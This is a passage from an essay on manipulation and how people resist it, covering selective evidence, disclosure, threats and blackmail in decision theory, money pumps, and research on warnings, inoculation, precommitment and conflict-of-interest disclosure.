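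How much she should now believe depends on how she thinks he chose the trials:

- **He ran only three.** Each favourable trial counts 7 to 3 in the product's favour, so together they count 343 to 27. She should be 93 per cent confident that the product works.
- **He ran ten and would have shown any three successes.** She learns only that at least three trials succeeded. This is almost certain if the product works, but it would also happen about 62 per cent of the time if it didn't. Her confidence should rise only from 50 to 62 per cent.
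- **He ran ten and would have shown every success.** Three successes then mean seven failures, and she should be only 3 per cent confident.

In each case, the customer could apply Bayes' rule perfectly. If she wrongly but reasonably believes there were only three trials, the seller has deceived her without saying anything false or relying on any fault in her reasoning. This would count as manipulation on most accounts, and it also fails the disclosure test. If the seller said, "I ran ten trials and picked three that went well," her confidence would drop by at least 31 percentage points. Iago could deceive a perfectly rational Othello in much the same way if he was careful enough about the evidence.

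A sensible customer would allow for the possibility of hidden trials, but she would have to estimate how many there were and how the seller chose among them. Good reasoning can't fully make up for not knowing these things.

### When silence is bad news

Customers can sometimes learn a lot from what a seller leaves out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a market in which buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year. Both models assume that sellers can withhold information but can't lie.

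Imagine ten sellers whose products are worth £1, £2 and so on up to £10, each with a certificate that proves its value. If they all kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, £5.50, so the sellers of products worth £6 or more would show their certificates. Buyers would then know that the remaining products were worth £5 or less, and would pay only their average, £3. That would lead the sellers of the £4 and £5 products to show their certificates too, and so on until only the seller of the £1 product had nothing to gain by showing one. Economists call this unravelling. As *False Modesty* puts it, sellers have to disclose mediocre and even bad news so that buyers don't suspect something worse.

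The argument that rational customers hardly need protection from selective evidence assumes that they know the seller has the information and that it costs him nothing to prove it. But the customer for the stain remover may not know whether the other seven trials took place, and a small company with an excellent product may be unable to afford a certificate.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the speaker doesn't know what his audience wants. A job applicant who can't tell whether the interviewer shares her politics may say nothing about them, whatever they are. Bond and Zeng (2018) studied this kind of silence and also mention research by Bederson and colleagues, who found that the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene ratings, while relatively good ones displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A diner who treated every missing rating as bad news would avoid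 some of the best restaurants.

Punishing sellers who withhold what they know can make them withhold it more often. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), a seller who hides his estimate of an asset's value may have to pay the buyer damages. Raising the damages, or the chance that the buyer catches him, makes him disclose less often. One possible reason is that buyers will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation when he turns out to have hidden something.

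### Why threats work on rational people

Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people know, from changing their incentives, for instance by threatening them. A rational agent who understands where a piece of information came from can't expect to do worse by having it, because she could always ignore it. But a threat can leave her worse off however well she reasons.

Suppose Irving threatens to sulk all weekend unless Tonya does X. On Noggle's account, this kind of manipulative pressure works only if Tonya gives in against her own judgement, which she wouldn't do if she were perfectly rational. But if she would mind a weekend of sulking more than doing X, giving in is her best choice, and Irving can rely on her to do so because she is rational.

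Sulking would also hurt Irving. If he gains 10 from getting his way and loses 2 from a weekend of sulking, the threat benefits him on average only if Tonya yields more than one time in six. If he made the threat six times and she yielded once, he would gain 10 once and lose 2 five times, so he would break even.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out a general version of this calculation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) points out that a person has to carry out a promise if it works, but a threat only if it fails. If Tonya gives in, Irving doesn't have to sulk, so he loses nothing by having made the threat.

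Irving can also lose less when a threat fails by threatening only a chance of punishment. If he hints that he might be in a bad mood, and Tonya thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of it, she still does better to give in, because she would lose 4 on average by refusing and only 3 by giving in. But Irving now loses only 1 on average when she refuses, so he comes out ahead if she gives in more than one time in eleven. Vague threats can therefore be worth making to people who seldom give in.

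### A policy of refusing

If Irving knows that Tonya never gives in to threats, he can expect only to lose by threatening her. She loses 8 each time she refuses and he sulks, and 3 each time she gives in. So if giving in would lead him to threaten her every weekend, a policy of refusing is better for her as long as it reduces his threats to fewer than three weekends in eight.

Once he has made the threat, giving in seems better than refusing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) suggests that an agent should choose a whole *policy*, a rule for responding to anything she might observe, instead of judging each act separately. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies a similar idea to a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. Once the program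 is running, she can't stop it herself. She can perfectly predict what the victim will do, and she runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

The paper compares three possible victims. Carl judges his options by what they would cause, and Eve judges hers by what they would be evidence of. Both would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so they pay, and the blackmailer targets them because she knows they will. Fiona follows functional decision theory, so she asks what would happen if her way of making decisions led to each answer, given that the blackmailer has predicted the answer. If it led her to refuse, the blackmailer wouldn't run the program. Fiona would therefore refuse, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

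Fiona's policy still works if the blackmailer occasionally makes a mistake. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 9 in every 10,000 refusers, refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she would lose by always paying. If the error rate is above one in a thousand, paying is better. Refusing is therefore a better policy when the threatened harm isn't vastly greater than the demand, or when the threatener is very good at telling who will refuse.

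Critics think that following functional decision theory requires too great a sacrifice from people who are already in trouble. If the blackmailer has made a mistake and Fiona already has the letter, refusing will cost her $1,000,000, and it is too late to avoid the blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* reports that the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz object to the theory's recommendation in a similar but more extreme case, where someone is supposed to burn to death because a predictor almost never makes the mistake that put her in that position. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called this kind of recommendation "insane".

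But both sides can agree that it helps to commit to refusing before any threat arrives. Eve and Carl would pay to do so. They disagree with Fiona only about what it is rational to do without such a commitment, so an agent who can make one is protected whichever theory is right.

Eve can also be exploited without a threat. She hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor then writes to tell her that he sent the letter because either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. Eve pays, because paying would be excellent evidence that her house is fine, but her payment has no effect on whether there are termites. Carl and Fiona refuse to pay. If Eve's way of making decisions were the rational one, a rational person could be exploited by someone who told her only the truth.

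### When refusing doesn't work

A policy of refusing deters Irving because sulking makes him worse off. If it didn't, the threat would be worth making even if Tonya yielded only one time in a thousand. If he would enjoy sulking, he is giving her a *warning* rather than a threat in Schelling's sense. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police probably means to do it anyway, and a trespasser who ignored her on principle would only get himself arrested. So a good policy distinguishes threats from warnings, which gives threateners a reason to present their threats as warnings.

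The threatener also has to learn about the policy in time. Schelling advises the target to show her obstinacy before the threatener is committed, because showing it afterwards may only ensure that both sides suffer. It can be even better to be visibly unable to comply. Time locks on bank vaults work this way, since there is little point in threatening a manager who can't open the vault. Schelling also mentions universities that don't let instructors change a recorded grade, which protects the instructors from students' threats.

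One person's refusal may not help if the threatener can't tell her apart from people who give in. Imagine a gang with the same gains and costs as Irving that threatens every shopkeeper in a town. If one shopkeeper in five pays, the threats are profitable overall, and the gang breaks the windows of everyone who refuses. Breaking windows may even benefit the gang by making the next shopkeeper more likely to pay. The shopkeepers need a policy of refusal that nearly all of them follow, or some way of showing the gang who won't pay.

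If both sides commit themselves, they may reach an outcome neither wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that make such clashes less harmful without changing who is likely to win. In one example, each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, each loses 9. The players agree in advance to play a substitute game and make binding commitments to act on its result. In the substitute, each loses only 2 if both dare, and no outcome is worse for either player than before. Since each player's payoffs keep the same relative sizes, neither has a new reason to dare or swerve. The agreement doesn't stop either side from making threats, and it works only if both can bind themselves.

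### Trading in circles

Inconsistent preferences provide another way to exploit someone. A man comparing three phones on camera, battery and weight might prefer whichever of any two is better in at least two respects. Phone A has the best camera, the second-best battery and the worst weight. B has the best weight, the second-best camera and the worst battery. C has the best battery, the second-best weight and the worst camera. He would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

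He owns phone A. A dealer offers him C for it, and he accepts because he prefers C. He then exchanges C for B, which he prefers to C. Finally, the dealer offers him A in return for B and £5. He prefers A to B, so he pays. He now has the phone he started with and £5 less, and the dealer can begin again. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses series of trades like this to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The dealer needn't lie or pressure him, since each trade gives him something he prefers to what he had.

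He could protect himself by seeing where the trades are leading and refusing to start, as *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains. But that paper and the book *Money-Pump Arguments* both describe other series of offers that work even on people who think ahead. The book also argues that resolving to stick to a plan is not a satisfactory solution. It says that agents with foresight can avoid this kind of exploitation, even if the offers never end, if their preferences are consistent in the way standard decision theory requires.

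## What helps people resist manipulation?

Consistent preferences would have saved the phone owner his £5, but they wouldn't help a customer who believes a false deadline or a daughter who feels guilty too easily. Most people reason imperfectly and need defences that work anyway. They can prepare before anyone tries to manipulate them, change how they respond during the attempt, or arrange their surroundings so that manipulation does less damage.

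### Warnings

Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined experiments in which researchers warned some people that they would soon hear a message opposing their views. Across 17 studies, the messages persuaded warned people less than unwarned people (*d* = −0.38). The average warned person was more resistant to persuasion than about 65 per cent of unwarned people.

Warnings seem to work by getting people to argue silently against the message. Six experiments compared topics that mattered more or less to people, such as exams that a university would introduce soon or only years later. The warning had a large effect when the topic mattered (*d* = −0.92) and practically none when it didn't (−0.01). It also had no clear effect when researchers kept people busy with another task before the message.

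People who had been warned about a message but hadn't yet heard it moved *towards* its position (*d* = 0.37 in 20 studies), especially if they expected to hear from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people do this to protect their pride, since someone who already half agrees won't feel gullible when she gives in. The shift mostly disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message.

Warnings have a drawback, because people who expect an attack defend what they already think. The warnings in these experiments were about persuasion in general, honest or not, and Wood and Quinn found no sign that the warnings' effect depended on how strong the arguments that followed were. A warning that protected Othello from Iago might therefore also stop him from listening to a friend who told him the truth.

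### Practice on weak examples

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to persuasion as they do to a virus, through exposure to a weak dose. He tested this method, which psychologists call inoculation, on beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who had read weak objections to a belief, along with answers to them, were better at resisting a later attack on the belief than students who had read only arguments for it.

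Recent versions of psychological inoculation teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of preparing them for particular claims. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made 90-second videos that used harmless, funny examples to explain five techniques, including emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched one of these videos were better at recognising the technique in invented posts than those who watched an unrelated video (*d* = 0.28 to 0.68). The videos had less effect on which posts people said they would share, and for two of the five techniques this effect wasn't statistically significant.

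The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some viewers to name the technique used in one headline, and compared their answers with those of similar users who hadn't seen the video. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better by at most 4.5 percentage points (*h* = 0.09). This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

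People scrolling through social media aren't usually asked to spot manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) put the video about emotional language into a simulated feed and told people to use the feed as they normally would. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts when every post had been invented to test that one technique (*d* = 0.16), but not when the feed also included posts using other techniques or when it used real tweets instead. The real tweets were a slightly unfair test, because an emotional tweet needn't be manipulative, but that doesn't explain why the video also failed in the mixed feed.

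These two studies also provide little evidence of how long the training's effects last, because the YouTube viewers answered within a day and the people in the simulated feed went on scrolling straight after the video.

### More discerning or just more suspicious?

People can catch more manipulation just by becoming more suspicious of everything. Suppose that 10 of every 100 messages a woman receives are manipulative. She recognises six of them, but also wrongly suspects 18 of the 90 honest ones. After a training course she recognises eight, but wrongly suspects 36. According to signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such judgements, she has become more inclined to suspect any message, but no better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones.

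Researchers disagree about whether inoculation has this effect. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Two of these researchers had also worked on the videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested.

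*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation and media literacy training didn't make people better at telling true from false, but made them more likely to call information false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* similarly reports that a popular inoculation game made players more likely to answer "false" but had little if any effect on their ability to tell the difference. But players may only have started using the rating scale differently, rather than becoming more distrustful.

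The debate isn't settled, so anyone who runs such training should check that people still believe true claims afterwards. In the 30 experiments, paying people to be accurate improved their judgement without making them more suspicious. Perhaps people often have the skill to spot a false claim but don't make the effort to use it.

### Knowing one's own weak points

Most people think persuasion works mainly on others, so they may not apply a general warning to themselves. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to notice when an advertisement relied on a fake authority, such as an actor dressed as a stockbroker. Just telling students they were vulnerable did little. The lesson worked better when students first judged one of these advertisements and the researchers then pointed out that it had fooled them.

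Self-knowledge can also help people notice when an advertiser is exploiting their personality. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed women ten beauty advertisements, half written for extraverts and half for introverts. Women who had just filled in a short questionnaire and learned how extraverted they were correctly judged whether an advertisement targeted their own personality 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a control group. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even when participants weren't told their results, but a description of extraversion alone didn't.

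However, they measured only whether people *recognised* the targeting, not whether it still persuaded them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of 432 to 669 people each, who rated how persuasive they found real political advertisements. They found advertisements that matched their personality more persuasive, and a pop-up saying that the text seemed tailored to them made no meaningful difference, although the studies could have detected a drop of 5 per cent.

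These were ratings, not votes. The participants may also have reacted sensibly, since a tailored advertisement can still make a good point, so the pop-up gave them no strong reason to reject the advertisement's message. Sagarin's students, by contrast, learned that the stockbroker was an actor, which gave them a strong reason to ignore his advice about shares.

### Slowing things down

People who feel hurried are usually advised to wait, but in the experiments that Wood and Quinn combined, a delay of a few minutes made no reliable difference on its own. People who wrote down their thoughts gave in less. A whole night might do more, since guilt and excitement fade. Even so, a customer who puts off buying a kitchen until tomorrow should probably spend part of the evening listing what the salesman told her and what she could check. She will sometimes miss a real bargain by waiting. Waiting also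 won't help parents whose teenager is nagging them, because the teenager will keep nagging.

She could also ask someone else. Othello questions Emilia, who attends his wife, Desdemona, and Emilia swears that Desdemona is faithful. But Iago has already made him so suspicious that he dismisses her answer. A second opinion works best if the target decides whom to trust before anyone can discredit them. It also helps to show the adviser the letter or contract itself, because someone who hears only the target's summary may repeat her mistakes.

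Asking an influencer what he wants, and what he gains if the target agrees, takes little effort. He may lie, but a specific claim is easier to check than a vague impression of goodwill. Asking helps less when the influence doesn't depend on secrecy. For example, when Jones accused his wife of seducing him to keep him from his poker game, she cheerfully admitted it.

### Arguments that one can't answer

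Some arguments are too difficult for the target to check, however long she waits. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls a friend's complaint that people often don't accept a conclusion even after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that getting everyone to accept such conclusions would be "a terrible idea". He expects that he could out-argue the average uneducated person, and it would be unwise for that person to adopt a new belief every time Alexander won.

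It can be reasonable for a listener to admit that she has no reply to an argument and still keep her opinion. If a skilled speaker can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims and also for 90 per cent of false ones, a convincing case from him is no evidence that his claim is true.

Such a policy could have saved Jacques, who killed himself because he couldn't refute James's arguments against God's existence. He could have said that he had no answer yet and wouldn't stake his life on arguments he had only recently encountered.

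But the policy also blocks good arguments. In the 1950s, a smoker who didn't understand the statistics on lung cancer could have used it to justify continuing to smoke. This would have suited the tobacco companies, which only needed him to think he couldn't tell whom to believe, even if they never convinced him that cigarettes were safe. People who grow up in a closed community could likewise use the policy to ignore everything outsiders tell them.

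It seems best to apply the policy more strictly the more drastic the proposed action is. A smoker who quits because of a bad argument loses some pleasure and can start again next week, but Jacques couldn't undo what he did. The smoker could also ask a few doctors with no connection to the tobacco companies, who were able to check what he couldn't.

### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, and that he would be wrecked if he did. He blocks his sailors' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story to explain precommitment, in which someone limits her own future choices because she expects to choose badly. The wax keeps the sailors from hearing the song, while the ropes keep Ulysses from acting on it. Similarly, someone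 who often buys things because of a shop's emails can unsubscribe, or delete her saved card details from its site so that buying takes longer.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested precommitment with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Only 28 per cent accepted. After a year, the average savings of all 710, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. A locked account also gives its owner an honest excuse when a relative presses her for money, though the experiment wasn't about manipulation. A commitment that others know about can discourage them from applying pressure in the first place, as Fiona's policy of refusing blackmail does.

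Precommitment binds people even when they have a good reason to change course. If the ship had caught fire, the sailors would still have ignored Ulysses's orders to untie him. Precommitment also gives power to whoever enforces it. If Tonya tells Irving not to let her go back to her former partner "whatever it takes", she is relying on him to know when she has really changed her mind. She might do better to ask him only to make her wait a week and talk to her sister first.

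Cooling-off periods give people time to reverse a decision. European law, for example, gives most online shoppers 14 days to cancel. This helps against hurry and guilt, which wear off, but much less against a false belief, which may last until somebody corrects it. The customer also has to get round to cancelling, and a shop can make that tedious.

The most thorough defence is to leave. An influencer who adapts to what the target does can't keep adapting once he stops hearing from her. But the target also loses whatever was good about the relationship or platform. When Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, the participants became somewhat happier and less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. For a woman with a violent husband, leaving may take money she doesn't have, and it may be dangerous.

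### When the influencer owns up

Telling people that someone is trying to influence them often isn't enough to help them resist, so we can't rely on disclosure requirements alone. The pop-ups about tailored advertisements had no meaningful effect, and nudges generally work about as well when the people using them disclose them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people's judgments less accurate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had seen the jar up close sent each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers knew about this conflict of interest, these advisers exaggerated more, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not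 by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and added a little to make up for it. Or they may have felt that, after a fair warning, the guessers could look after themselves. In later experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. People trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient whose surgeon discloses earning more from operations might therefore do well to go home before deciding.

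In the coin experiment, the guessers learned that the advisers had a motive to exaggerate, but not that they were actually doing so. If an adviser had said, "I think it's $20, but I'm telling you $24," his exaggeration would have stopped working. So an influence doesn't pass the disclosure test just because it survives a vague disclosure.

### Who should have to do the defending?

Nearly all these defences require effort from the target. Suppose a company adds a misleading screen to its website, and a careful user needs ten seconds to see through it. If a million people each do this, they spend almost 2,800 hours defending themselves against something that one designer may have made in an afternoon. The company could save them that time by removing the screen, and it knows from its test results what the screen does.

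Defences that depend on skill also protect people unequally. People who are exhausted, ill or new to the language will find it harder to list their thoughts or question a salesman, and manipulators have good reason to seek them out. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues want training like their questionnaire to be part of a mix of policies that also makes platforms more transparent.

Few people learn to protect themselves by clicking through misleading screens. The concern that people who rely on others for protection never learn to protect themselves is therefore not a good reason to leave those screens alone.

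In private life, people often have nobody else to defend them, so it may help Janice to practise saying that she understands Mike's fear and is still going to Brazil. But if she can't say it, Mike is still the one who has done wrong, just as a pickpocket is to blame even if his victim left her bag open.

### Can suspicion go too far?

Garnett thinks autonomy consists in being hard for others to control. Becoming more suspicious doesn't always make people harder to control, because suspicion is itself easy to exploit. Iago ruins Othello by making him suspicious of the two people most loyal to him. Someone who always does the opposite of what experts advise is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys them, since a manipulator need only tell her that the experts advise against what he wants her to do.

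Suspicion can also reduce autonomy when nobody is exploiting it. Someone who examines every kindness for a hidden motive is a little like Raz's hunted woman, because she has less attention left for her own plans. She also has fewer options, because friendship, marriage and most kinds of work involve relying on people before they have proved trustworthy. And if she rejects good advice along with bad, she will often fail to get what she wants.

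It makes sense to be most suspicious where manipulation is common and mistakes do serious harm. A woman who hangs up on every stranger who phones offering shares loses almost nothing. If she treats her sister with the same suspicion, she may lose the person most likely to notice when somebody else is manipulating her.
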